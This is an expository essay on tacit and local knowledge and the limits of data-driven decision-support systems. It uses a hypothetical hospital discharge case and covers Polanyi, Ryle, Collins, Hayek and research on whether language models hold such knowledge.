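# Tacit and local knowledge, and the limits of data-driven optimisation

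## The claim, and four things a record can miss

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in what they do but cannot fully put into words. Local knowledge is knowledge of particular people, places and moments. The people who are there hold it, and it often goes out of date quickly. Both affect how far organisations should rely on decision-support systems, which are software that predicts or recommends something about a case but leaves a person some part in the decision. These systems work from the record, which is everything about a case that someone has written down, measured or stored in a form the system can use. Philosophers, economists and researchers who study work have long argued that records leave out things that matter. Many of them conclude that practitioners, the people who do the work and meet the cases, should have discretion, the authority to decide a case by their own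 judgement. A practitioner overrides the system by departing from its recommendation.

The argument is harder to assess than it looks, partly because "the nurse knew something the computer didn't" can mean several different things.

### One discharge, four gaps

In a hypothetical case, an 81-year-old man is recovering from a hip operation. On Tuesday morning the hospital's discharge system recommends sending him home, but his nurse thinks this is a mistake.

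A nurse thinks a patient looks wrong. His pulse, temperature and blood pressure are normal and he insists he is fine, but something in the way he answers bothers her, and she can't tell the doctor what it is. The record leaves out what she has noticed, which is tacit knowledge in the sense of the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who coined the term.

She also knows the current situation of the family and the ward. The man's daughter, who would normally stay with him, has been in bed with flu since Sunday. The surgeon has just cancelled two days of operations, so the man's bed would be empty if he went home. Neither fact will be true by Thursday. The gap here is in local knowledge, on which the economist Friedrich Hayek based a well-known case for leaving decisions to people on the spot.

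The record also lists him as living with his wife, but she died in March. Her death is easy to state and the fact will not go out of date, but nobody has entered it.

Her remaining reason is already in the record. On admission the man told staff that he dreaded going home before he could climb his own stairs, and someone ticked the box for it. Yesterday the physiotherapist entered that he can't climb them yet. But the designers built the software to reduce bed-days and readmissions, so it gives his dread no weight.

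Her unease, the news about the daughter and the ward, and the wife's death are all private information, meaning facts about a case that the human decision-maker has and the system does not, whether or not anyone could record them. The man's dread is not private, because the software has that fact too. The nurse and the software give it different weight, so more data would not settle the disagreement. In practice the gaps are hard to separate. Her unease might come from signs she could list if pressed, and the daughter's flu could go into a free-text note if anyone had the time.

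Some hospital warning systems include a "worried" criterion, which lets nurses call for help on intuition when a patient's vital signs are still in the normal range. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) describe this criterion in *When Nurses Worry* and trace the worry largely to knowing the patient. "It's not just the numbers," says a nurse quoted in *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non‐Technical Skills*.

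Kocar, Rieger and colleagues (2026) found the local gap in a discharge model, which they tested on 169 surgical patients aged 70 and over in Ulm, Germany (*Standard-of-care vs. machine learning-recommended discharge destinations for geriatric surgical inpatients*). They scored the model by how often it agreed with two experienced geriatricians, whose advice drew on in-person consultations. The model agreed with them in 82% of cases, and the hospital's routine decisions agreed in 73%. But the geriatricians recommended a rehabilitation facility for nine patients, and the model identified none of them. The advice was based solely on bed availability for three of the nine, and on concerns about care after discharge for five. Kocar and colleagues conclude that these placements depend on situational factors that health records cannot reliably predict, and that AI should not dictate them. With so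 few examples to learn from, though, the model might have missed these patients anyway.

### Prediction, objective, recommendation

People tend to confuse three parts of what such software does. A prediction is an estimate of what will happen, such as the chance that a patient returns to hospital within 30 days. The objective is the quantity the designers built the system to maximise or minimise. The recommendation is the option that scores best on the objective, given the predictions.

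Suppose the system in the invented case estimates the man's chance of readmission at 12% if he goes home today and 9% if he stays two more days. It aims to minimise bed-days and counts a readmission as six. Going home then uses 0.12 × 6 = 0.72 expected bed-days, while staying uses 2 + 0.09 × 6 = 2.54, so the system recommends sending him home.

The nurse's reasons affect different parts of this calculation. The wife's death and the daughter's flu change the prediction. With nobody in the house, the man's chance of coming back might really be 25%. The total for going home would then be 1.5 bed-days, still below the 2.54 for staying. The recommendation flips only if the chance passes about 42%, so a missing fact can be true and important to the patient without changing the answer, at least on the system's own terms. The cancelled operations change the value of a bed-day. If the bed would stand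 empty anyway, the total for staying falls to 0.54 and the recommendation flips. The man's dread changes the objective. If the hospital decided that sending him home before he can manage his stairs is as bad as two lost bed-days, the total for going home would rise to 2.72. Staying would remain at 2.54, because he should manage the stairs by Thursday, and the recommendation would flip with every prediction unchanged. The nurse's unease also belongs in the prediction, but nobody knows what number to put on it.

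Many real systems make a prediction and leave the decision to people. Sperber, Haas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Adoption of a Readmission Clinical Decision Support Tool*, studied one at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina. The software uses age, laboratory results, diagnoses, medications, types of orders and past use of the hospital to produce a score from 0 to 100 with a red, yellow or green code. Staff decide what to do about a red patient. The objective comes from them and from the hospital's incentives, which conflict. The US agency that runs Medicare cuts payments to hospitals with too many readmissions, but the hospital also wants short stays, and preventing a readmission can take a longer one. The score gives doctors no way to weigh a shorter stay against a lower risk of readmission.

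Readmission is itself a proxy, something people measure in place of what they care about. A man who spends three frightened weeks at home and never returns to hospital counts as a success by that measure.

### "The model has all the data"

Someone defending the recommendation might tell the nurse that the model has all the data. The model may have everything in the record and still lack relevant facts about the case.

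The 12% is an estimate of how many patients with records like this man's are readmitted, not a measurement of him. Suppose five out of a hundred such patients have nobody at home, though their records show otherwise, and two of those five are readmitted, along with ten of the other ninety-five. The 12% is then exactly right for the hundred as a group but far too low for the five. An auditor who compared the predictions for all hundred with their readmissions would find no error, because nothing in the records separates the five from the rest.

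In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, the software engineering researcher Mary Shaw (2026) describes visiting a chemical plant that had just installed a central control room with data from all over the plant. The company found that this gave it less control than it had expected. Experienced operators had been catching problems early by noticing a new smell, a change of sound or a whiff of oil as they walked around, and the smells didn't reach the control room. Shaw calls what reaches a computer a "digital shadow", which can be accurate and still leave out most of the object.

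Records also leave out information they were designed to hold. The invented widower's record included his living situation, but that entry was missing for 55% of the patients whose records went into *Diagnosis-specific readmission risk prediction using electronic health data*. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records*, cite an earlier finding that nursing documentation captured only 40% of what nurses did. Some entries are also wrong. One of the twelve nurses they interviewed, all at a single Chinese hospital, described marking blood transfusions as finished while the blood was still running, because a formula set the time by which they should have ended. Twelve interviews can't show how common this is, but a model trained on those entries would have complete data on transfusion times, some of them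 false.

### The argument for discretion

None of this yet shows that the nurse should get her way. The full argument needs four premises:

1. Something that bears on the case is missing from the record or from the objective.
2. The practitioner has access to it.
3. The practitioner uses it well enough to improve decisions on balance.
4. Nobody can record it, or get a system to learn it, at acceptable cost.

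So the practitioner should be able to overrule the system.

Each premise can fail on its own. A fact missing from the record may add nothing, because other entries already carry the same information. *Assessing the impact of social determinants of health on predictive models* tested this for hospital readmissions. Adding social facts about patients did not meaningfully improve prediction for patients in general, but it helped for patients aged 65 or older, obese patients and those on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Whether the record lacks something relevant therefore depends on the patient group, and an average across all patients can hide the groups for whom it matters.

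Access can also fail, sometimes because of the system. The operators in Shaw's control room kept their authority over the plant but lost the sensory cues that had made that authority valuable. *Advancing beyond the system* describes a milder case in an ethnographic study of nurses who remotely monitored patients with chronic lung disease. The nurses often found the software's alerts inaccurate and looked beyond its colour codes to a patient's other illnesses and condition over recent weeks. But they spent less time on patients with a green code, which made them less likely to discover a fact that would justify overriding a wrong one. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, argues more generally that a person who has only the system's output to go on cannot contribute anything meaningful to the decision.

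Intuition is least reliable on the premise about good use, because people remember the override that saved someone. Judging whether discretion helps on balance means counting the other overrides too. If a nurse overrides a hundred recommendations, improving thirty outcomes and worsening forty by about as much, her discretion does net harm, even though she did know something in the thirty cases.

Knowing the patient does not guarantee a better forecast. In *Clinicians can independently predict 30-day hospital readmissions*, Miller, Nguyen and colleagues (2018) asked doctors and nurses to estimate the chance of readmission for 359 patients leaving a general medicine ward. They compared the answers with the LACE index, a simple score based on length of stay, urgency of admission, other illnesses and recent emergency visits. They measured accuracy as the chance that a patient who came back had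 received a higher risk rating than one who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Senior doctors scored 0.69, trainee doctors 0.64, nurses 0.63 and the index 0.62. All of these forecasts were weak, and the differences between the clinicians and the index were not statistically significant. In *Predicting hospital readmission risk*, readmissions rose from 9% to 25% across the index's three risk levels, and from 12% to 21% across the physicians' own. Only the first trend was statistically significant, but with about 200 patients this is weak evidence that the index predicts better. One plausible reason for weak forecasts is that staff rarely learn how their discharges turn out. Sperber and colleagues note that readmissions are uncommon and that the team that discharged the patient often doesn't handle them.

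*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves that a system's advice would never make a person do worse if she knew exactly how her own information and the system's output relate to the outcome, and combined them perfectly. In this model, if she does worse with the system than alone, the cause is how she combines the two. Real people give each source too much or too little weight, and Meyer warns that the result can be worse than leaving the decision entirely to either the person or the software. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues report in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017) that bail judges appear to treat noise as signal.

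With the unweighted gap, whether an override improved a decision depends on the objective used to score it. If the nurse kept the man in because of his dread, an evaluator who counts bed-days and readmissions will mark her override as an error, and will be right by that measure. Kleinberg and colleagues ask for clarity about which payoffs are in scope for this kind of reason. Practitioners who look inaccurate may be pursuing a different objective, or they may simply be inaccurate and claim a different objective afterwards.

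Finally, the missing thing may be easy to record. Entering the death of the man's wife takes a few seconds, so a better record would be a more natural remedy than a standing power of override. The daughter's flu is harder, because someone would have to enter and delete such facts every few days for every patient. Even the nurse's unease can be recorded to some extent. In *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), nurses on four wards at the Mayo Clinic rated their worry about each patient from 0 to 4, over 31,159 patient-shifts. Patients rated 3 or 4 had a 2.6% daily risk of transfer to intensive care, against a baseline of 0.15%. Worried nurses usually also rang a doctor, which may itself have led to some of the transfers. Reviewers who did not know the scores provided a cleaner check, confirming 380 of the 492 deteriorations that nurses had flagged. Nurses with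 less than a year's experience were right less often, at 68% against 79%.

This is good evidence that nurses have information and can use it. It also weakens the case for letting them overrule the system, because once a nurse has entered a 3, the software can use it too. Her observations are still indispensable, but someone else could weigh them. It is unclear how far this argument extends. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* sorted 37 signs behind such worry into ten indicators. A nurse could write down most of these, but one was "knowing without a rationale".

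Whether a person or an algorithm should make the final decision depends on more than accuracy. Meyer points to European data-protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to purely algorithmic decisions on important aspects of their lives, and to the wish for someone who can answer for the outcome. But an organisation can keep a person in the process mainly to take the blame. Human discretion is also slower, since a person needs minutes for a credit application and software can process thousands in an hour. People are inconsistent too. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan writes that in criminal courts, different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and a single judge varies from day to day. On the invented ward, two patients with the same history and needs might go home on different days because different nurses were on shift, and some people would object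 to that even if the average decision improved.

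## Tacit knowledge, or skill that people cannot fully state

A nurse may think her patient looks wrong without being able to say why. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy, described this kind of knowledge in detail in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). He wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." His best-known example is recognising a face. People can pick out a friend among thousands of strangers but can say very little about how they do it.

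Witnesses can give the police some idea of a face by using an Identikit, choosing a nose, a mouth and a hairline from a stock of drawings until the result looks like the person they saw. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) repeats Polanyi's point that the kit works only because witnesses can match the drawings against the face they remember, and that they can't say how they do the matching.

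### From the clues to the whole

Polanyi explained such cases by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A woman driving a nail watches the nail. She also feels the handle against her palm and uses that feeling to guide the next stroke, without attending to it. Polanyi called her awareness of the nail focal and her awareness of the feeling in her palm subsidiary. In his terms, she attends from the feeling to the nail. A man exploring a dark hole with a stick learns to do the same. At first he notices the stick pressing on his fingers, but after some practice he notices what the tip is touching. He still feels the pressure and relies on it to sense what is at the tip.

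Focusing on the individual clues disrupts the skill. A pianist who starts watching her fingers may stumble, and something similar could happen to the nurse if a doctor asks what exactly is bothering her. She would have to examine the man's colour, then his speech, then the way he holds his cup, and each might look fine alone.

So experts may be poor at describing their own skill, at least while using it. Someone else could still find the clues by filming the patient, or the nurse could work out afterwards what she had noticed. Chuma and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge that comes out when someone asks a new question from knowledge that stops working once a person spells it out.

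Polanyi also made a much broader claim, that "all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge". People can follow a written rule only if they understand it and see that it applies. A discharge protocol may require confused patients to stay, but a nurse still has to recognise confusion. If Polanyi is right, writing more rules changes where hospital staff use judgement but never removes the need for it.

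### Ryle's regress and the reply to it

Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, had already argued in a 1945 lecture that skill cannot consist of known facts. He was attacking what he called intellectualism, the view that a person acts intelligently by first considering a truth about how to act and then following it. Ryle imagined a strong chess player who tells a weak one every rule and maxim he can think of. The weak player memorises them all but still plays badly because he doesn't see when to use which. The strong player could add a rule about when to use the others, but the weak player would have to apply that rule well too.

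Alva Noë quotes the modern statement of the argument in *Against intellectualism*. In steps, it runs:

1. Suppose that knowing how to do something is knowing a proposition about how to do it.
2. Anyone who acts uses knowledge of how to do that action.
3. Anyone who uses knowledge of a proposition considers that proposition.
4. Considering a proposition is itself an action.

If a person had to consider a proposition before acting, she would first have to use her knowledge of how to consider it. That would mean considering another proposition, and so on without end, so she would never act. People do act, so the supposition must be false. The *Knowledge How* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ryle's side as the majority opinion among academic philosophers since 1949.

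Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson disputed that consensus in *Knowing How* (2001). They replied that the argument uses "action" in two senses. People need know-how only for what they do on purpose, so they can digest food without knowing how. But people don't always consider a proposition on purpose when they use it. Someone leaving a room knows that turning the knob opens the door, and she uses that knowledge without rehearsing it. If she applies it automatically, she needs no further know-how to do so, and the regress stops.

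They then argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Someone who knows where to buy milk knows a true answer to the question of where to buy it, and "knows how" has the same grammar. Pavese's *Skill in Epistemology II* defines intellectualism similarly, as the view that a person who knows how to do something knows a true answer to the question "How could he himself do it?"

An obvious difficulty is that a ski instructor may recognise exactly the right way down a slope but be unable to ski it. Stanley and Williamson answer that a person can think of the same fact in different ways. A man who sees in a mirror that somebody's trousers are on fire may not realise that they are his own. Similarly, a person might know that a certain movement is a way to ski without knowing it in the practical way that guides the body. Löwenstein (2011), in *Knowledge-How, Linguistic Intellectualism, and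 Ryle's Return*, argues that this brings ability back into the account. It is hard to say what the practical way of knowing adds other than the ability to ski.

The main objection to the reply is Ellen Fridland's argument, in *Problems with Intellectualism*, that intellectualists cannot use automatic mechanisms to stop the regress and still account for skilled action. Ryle's chess players show why this objection is serious. The weak player already has all the facts but lacks whatever applies the right one at the right moment. If that is an automatic mechanism, then much of the skill lies in the mechanism rather than the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* adds that opponents who start from inner states of grasping a proposition assume what Ryle disputed, since he denied that intelligent action needs any special inner act or state behind it.

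Whether skill is a kind of factual knowledge matters less than one might expect to what a record can hold. Even if Stanley and Williamson are right that a cyclist's skill is knowledge of a fact, she may be able to express that fact only by getting on the bicycle and saying "like this", so a programmer would have nothing to enter.

### Lasers, bicycles and communities

Harry Collins, a sociologist who has studied gravitational-wave physicists for 45 years, thinks people use "tacit" for three kinds of knowledge that go unstated for different reasons. Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't, perhaps because they keep it secret or don't realise that anyone needs it. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, such as knowing how to balance. Collective tacit knowledge lies in a community's practices, and people learn it by taking part in them.

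Collins's study of the TEA laser is the classic case of relational knowledge. This laser sends high-voltage pulses through gas at atmospheric pressure, and many laboratories wanted one in its early days. Collins found that scientists who worked only from written sources failed, and that those who succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, explain one reason. The circuit diagram showed a capacitor connected to the top electrode. The capacitor was about the size and weight of a car battery, so a newcomer would stand it on the bench, and the laser would not work. Groups with a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode. This kept the connecting lead short, which lowered its inductance, or resistance to sudden changes in current. A visitor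 could copy the frame without understanding why it worked. The builders generally described the difference in terms of inductance only later.

Once someone had worked out that the lead had to be short, they could say so in one sentence. The laser is therefore good evidence that written instructions can leave out something crucial without their author noticing, but it does little to show that such things can't be put into words. Collins and Thorne accept that scientists can make any given piece of relational knowledge explicit, but say that new work keeps producing more of it. A hospital that wrote down all of its nurses' unwritten practices this year would have some new ones next year.

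Bicycle riding is harder to classify, because physicists have written down how balancing works and riders don't use it. Polanyi gave the rule himself. A rider who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the turn pushes her upright again. In a steady turn, the lean angle θ, the speed v and the radius of the curve r are related by

tan θ = v² / (g × r)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. A rider leaning 5 degrees at 3 metres per second needs a curve with a radius of about 10.5 metres. At twice the speed she needs one of 42 metres. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and a physicist who knows it will still fall off the first time.

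Collins's view, as reported in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026), is that the physics of cycling can be fully explained, but people can't calculate quickly enough to use it while riding. A machine with good sensors and a fast processor can, and engineers have built robots that ride bicycles.

Cheng rejects this explanation and argues that the obstacle is one of principle. His example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for Ding's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he has just used, which depends on the angle of his wrist. Cheng concludes that no set of if-then rules could capture a skill whose parts depend on one another continuously. He may be right about if-then rules, but interdependence alone doesn't make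 something impossible to write down. The bicycle equation relates three continuous quantities in one line, and differential equations do the same for far more complicated systems.

Collins also distinguishes balancing on a bicycle from riding it in traffic. A cyclist on a busy street has to know what a driver's glance means and who will give way, and both vary from city to city. Collins calls this collective knowledge and thinks it will be the hardest kind for machines to acquire.

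Collins found a more detailed example when he sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor, which claimed that the standard kind of detector could not work as everyone believed. One respondent called it professionally done, with clear figures and mostly well-explained equations, but they all chose not to pursue it. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the journal's authors mostly cited one another, and the paper looked like a familiar, outdated sort of attack on relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make these judgements mainly by talking to one another in small, closed groups, and that hardly any of it is written down as rules. The physicists gave reasons when Collins asked, but they couldn't give a rule for how much mutual citation is too much or when an unknown author might be worth their time.

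### Three claims about the unsayable

"She can't put it into words" can mean only that this person cannot state what she knows. Showing that nobody could state it takes further evidence, and so does showing that no machine could acquire it, but people often move from one claim to the next without that evidence.

A skill that seems learnable only through physical practice can sometimes be partly put into words. The Japanese company Matsushita began developing a home bread-making machine in 1985, but its engineers could not get it to knead properly. Ikuko Tanaka, a member of the software team, apprenticed herself to the head baker of an Osaka hotel and noticed that he twisted the dough while he stretched it. Her observation described the part of his skill that the machine needed. The engineers put ribs inside the dough case to imitate the twist, and after a year of trials they had a working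 prototype.

Management scholars disagree about what such cases show. Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi used this one to illustrate how firms convert tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. Chuma and colleagues summarise an objection from Haridimos Tsoukas, who thinks that skill always includes a part that people can display but not convert into explicit knowledge. Both views could be right about the bread. The machine makes a good loaf, but it cannot adjust to an unusual batch of flour as the baker probably can.

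| Ability | Can the skilled person state it? | Can anyone state it? | Can a machine do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneading dough | Not fully | An observer stated a crucial part | Yes, for standard loaves |
| Balancing a bicycle | Rarely | Yes, as physics | Yes |
| Recognising a face | No | Not as usable rules | Yes |
| Spotting a fringe paper | Partly | Partly | Disputed |

Face recognition is the clearest example of a machine acquiring a skill that nobody can state. The engineers who build face recognition systems can't say how to recognise a face any better than Polanyi could. Chuma and colleagues describe a commercial system that identifies up to 30 people at once from a webcam. Software turns each face into a long list of numbers that nobody can interpret, and a memory chip finds the closest match. Two of them work for the company that sells the system, but face recognition is now so common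 that the example hardly depends on their account.

### Polanyi's paradox

Tacit knowledge limits what can be automated in the traditional way, because the programmer has to specify every step. Tasks whose steps nobody can specify stay with people. In 2014 the economist David Autor called this "Polanyi's paradox" and used it to explain why jobs had grown at the top and bottom of the wage scale and shrunk in the middle. Computers had replaced many people in clerical work and repetitive production, which follow explicit procedures and often pay middling wages. They had replaced fewer people in professional work that calls for persuasion and creativity, or in manual work such as cleaning, where people have to adapt to whatever they find.

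The argument doesn't apply to programs that learn from examples, because nobody has to state rules for them to follow. To build a face recogniser, developers collect many photographs labelled with the right names. A training procedure then adjusts millions of numbers inside the program until its answers match the labels. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati noted in a 2021 column for Communications of the ACM that the breakthroughs in machine perception came only after the internet had made labelled images, voices and text plentiful.

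A reliable test can sometimes replace the examples. Polanyi argued that scientists need tacit foreknowledge even to search for a discovery, because otherwise they wouldn't know what to look for. Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, replied in 1976 that a searcher needs only a way of producing candidates and a test that recognises a solution. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, partly supports this reply, because it improved by playing against itself, with the rules of Go determining the winner. But Simon also expected people to be able to state the rules of thumb that guided such searches. AlphaGo did need something like a sense of where to look, which it acquired from games, and as Chuma and colleagues point out, nobody can state what guided it.

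So the nurse's inability to explain her unease does not by itself prevent a machine from learning what she knows. A more serious obstacle is that the record leaves out the old man's tone of voice and expression, so a program has no examples of those signs. Training also requires labels, which the Mayo Clinic's worry scores provide. They record which patients looked wrong, but not how they looked.

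When a program learns from examples, nobody can easily check what it has learned. Kambhampati notes that surgical ink marks beside harmless moles could mislead an approved system for detecting skin cancer. He also complains that some companies convert their written procedures into data so that a program can relearn them, when they could have given it the procedures directly. He argues that Polanyi's paradox has turned into "Polanyi's revenge", in which developers who once insisted on explicit rules for everything now refuse them even where good ones exist.

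Cheng goes further and claims that the valuable abilities of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are exactly those that no readable rules capture. He argues that a complete set of readable rules for such a model would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers in the 1980s built by interviewing specialists and coding their answers. Because expert systems are much weaker than language models, he concludes that no such set of rules can exist. This doesn't follow, because the weakness of the expert systems that people actually wrote is little evidence about every set of rules that anyone could write. Their history does support a more modest point, that the interviews and coding captured too little of what the specialists knew.

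### Whether language models have tacit knowledge

A machine can do things that people do by tacit knowledge, but whether it has tacit knowledge itself depends partly on the definition. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have it in a sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. For Davies, a system knows a rule tacitly if the rule isn't written out anywhere inside it but describes a structure that causes its behaviour. He set three conditions. The system's inputs and outputs must mean something. Inputs with a related meaning must go through a common internal cause, whereas a system that had only memorised its answers would have a separate cause for each. Those inputs must also share an internal feature that sends them to the common cause.

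Budding's evidence comes from an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They found numbers inside the model that seemed to store single facts and edited them. After one such edit, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin and gave matching answers to other questions, such as that a visitor walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. If the model had memorised separate sentences, changing one should have left the others unchanged. The edits mostly left unrelated facts unchanged.

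Davies thought that neural networks fail his last condition, because they represent the same word slightly differently in each context. Budding relaxes the condition to require only similar representations, so someone who thinks Davies's stricter version matters can reject the conclusion. Budding also reports that another team found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well as edits where the fact seemed to be stored, so the common cause may not be where Meng and colleagues looked.

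Budding uses "tacit" in a very different sense from Polanyi, who was concerned with what a person can say. Anyone can state that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but in Budding's example this knowledge is tacit because of how the model stores it. Even if Budding is right about GPT-J, the model might still lack anything like the physicists' intuitive sense that a paper is fringe.

Collins thinks that models lack collective knowledge, because people acquire it by belonging to a community. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might reproduce some of the physicists' verdicts from patterns in what physicists write. But when an idea is new, there is little writing about it to learn from, and models have no access to the conversations in which experts sort good ideas from bad. Collins and Thorne don't think that listening in would be enough either. Collins learned a great deal from decades of such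 conversations, but he says he still lacks what a general apprenticeship in physics would have given him.

Collins and Thorne's evidence is weaker than their argument. In April 2025 they gave 20 language models a new version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle in which a contestant picks one of three boxes, hoping to win a car. The host opens another box, shows a goat and offers a switch. Switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds. In the new version the players are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models recommended switching. The ten people whose answers Collins and Thorne kept all considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. That is a small group, and the researchers had discarded four other replies, two for giving no explanation. The models might also have recognised a famous puzzle and answered the usual question. That would be a failure to read the situation,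 but perhaps a shallow one.

A test closer to Collins's own field has a similar problem. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, asked several models to write up a supposed detection by LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses with a neutron star of ten solar masses. Only one or two of the models noticed that neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that LIGO could not detect such a heavy black hole, because its signal would be too low in frequency. People may well learn the detection limit mainly by working with the instrument. But the limit on neutron stars is in textbooks, so a lack of conversation with experts can't explain why models missed it. The prompt also asked for a paper, not a check, so the models may simply have followed the instructions.

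Collins and Thorne conclude that models fail on any kind of question that nobody has discussed in writing. Later results count against such a general claim. Chuma and colleagues mention a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, that came from work with an AI model in July 2026. They also mention a system called AlphaProof Nexus, which solved nine open problems from a list of 353 associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. No text contained those answers. Collins and Thorne had allowed that machines could contribute in fields whose methods are completely settled, and mathematics has an exact test for a proof. Their argument is stronger in fields that have no such test, where the community itself decides what counts as good work.

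Scholars disagree about how much of that work depends on collective knowledge. *The Relic Condition* (2026) uses Collins's categories to argue that academic publications expose much of their authors' relational knowledge, and that reviewing, teaching and advising depend heavily on that knowledge. If so, a machine could learn much of reviewing from published work. The example of Collins's physicists suggests the opposite, because they judged the fringe paper by standards they had absorbed from one another.

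In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer the most direct measurement so far. They gathered 317 million human judgements of 2.8 million texts, including votes on jokes, decisions on academic papers and awards for fiction. They then tried to predict the judgements from criteria that a program could check and from criteria described in words, such as "no stumbles read aloud", which a language model scored for each text. For comparison, they also trained a model on the texts and judgements without giving it any criteria.

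The trained model usually did better than the stated criteria. On short stories that readers had voted on, 144 stated criteria reached an accuracy of 0.665, on the same scale as the readmission forecasts, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The trained model reached 0.79, or about 0.73 after the researchers allowed for cues unrelated to quality. Better wording and more criteria would have closed little of the gap. In peer review, stated criteria accounted for 61% of what the trained model could predict about which papers a conference accepted, and 58% of what it could predict about citations. Stated criteria did surprisingly well on jokes, accounting for about 85% of what the model could predict on one large forum.

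The gap also tended to be wider when more people took part in a judgement, as one would expect if some of the standards belong to the group. Spangher and colleagues do not call the gap tacit knowledge, since they have only ruled out other explanations. Two readers who compared texts with large and small gaps could name some of the differences, such as clear writing, a twist or a new idea, so these qualities may be hard to specify rather than impossible to state.

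If the gap does reflect collective knowledge, the result is a problem for Collins. The trained model was fairly small, yet it learned part of what a community values from its members' choices. A machine can apparently imitate many of a community's verdicts without belonging to it. Collins could reply that the model still depends on the members, because their standards keep changing. The model cannot reflect a change in the field's taste until enough people have acted on it and someone has recorded their choices.

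## Local knowledge, and the case for leaving decisions with those on the spot

The nurse on the invented ward can't explain her unease, but she could easily report the daughter's flu and the cancelled operations. Local knowledge is often easy to state but known to few people and soon out of date. For example, perhaps only the driver and a dispatcher know that a lorry will drive from Leeds to London half empty on Thursday evening. Either could easily tell someone, but by Friday the information is useless.

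In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) used facts of this kind to argue about who should make economic decisions, joining a dispute about socialism. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises had argued that without private ownership of factories and machines there would be no market prices for them, so planners could not allocate them efficiently. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered in the 1930s that a planning board with enough information could set the prices itself, but Hayek denied that any board could have enough.

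### From half-filled ships to the "man on the spot"

Hayek granted that finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic if one mind knew every resource and everyone's preferences. His objection was that nobody has all this information, because it is scattered among millions of people in fragments that are incomplete and often contradictory. Lange later wrote that a computer could solve the equations for allocating resources in less than half a second, but solving them quickly does not answer Hayek's objection, because someone would still have to supply the information.

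A committee of experts might collect scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules, but Hayek was concerned with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include knowing that a machine stands idle for part of the day, or that there is surplus stock to draw on when supplies fail. He also describes a shipper who earns a living by filling empty space on tramp steamers, cargo ships without a fixed route. The shipper has to know that a particular ship has room, but doesn't need any theory that other people lack.

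People could try to report such facts to a central office, but Hayek thought this would fail, partly because the facts keep changing. He held that economic problems arise only because circumstances change, and that a factory keeps running because people make small adjustments every day, such as finding another supplier when the usual one doesn't deliver. By the time the office has gathered the reports and issued its orders, circumstances may have changed again.

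The other reason is that a central office would work from statistics, and to produce a statistic someone has to count different things as the same. A report that forty lorries in Yorkshire have spare room omits that one leaves for London at six with space for nine pallets, which is the fact a furniture maker with nine pallets to send needs. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave the decisions that depend on such facts to the "man on the spot". The political scientist James Scott later based a broader criticism of state planning on the kind of simplification that statistics require.

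The argument about statistics is weaker now than it was in 1945, because a computer can handle each lorry separately instead of adding them together. If each one reported its route and free space, software could match it with the furniture maker directly. Retailers have done something similar for decades. Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 its software was generating separate orders for each shop, and central managers were deciding what each would stock.

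A harder problem is that nobody knows in advance which facts will matter. The daughter's flu matters to the hospital only because her father might go home this week. To capture every such fact, the hospital would have to ask thousands of relatives about their health every day, and most of the answers would be of no use. The nurse finds out about the flu because she is talking to the family anyway.

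Writers on Hayek often conflate local and tacit knowledge. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* describes knowledge of time and place as embedded in practice and judgement. But one of its examples is a farmer who knows that a field drains poorly in its southeast corner. The farmer could tell a neighbour this in one sentence, and it will probably still be true in ten years. If a planning system lacks this information, it is probably because nobody asked the farmer for it.

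Hayek allowed that a person's special information could be used either by letting that person decide or by deciding "with his active coöperation". Cooperation could mean that the nurse reports the flu and a doctor or a program decides, so the argument gives her a part in a decision about an override but not necessarily the authority to make it.

### What a price passes on

A person on the spot also needs to know what is happening elsewhere. Hayek's answer was the price system, which he illustrated with tin. If a new use for tin appears somewhere, or a mine closes, the price rises and people who use tin economise, although most of them do not know which of the two happened.

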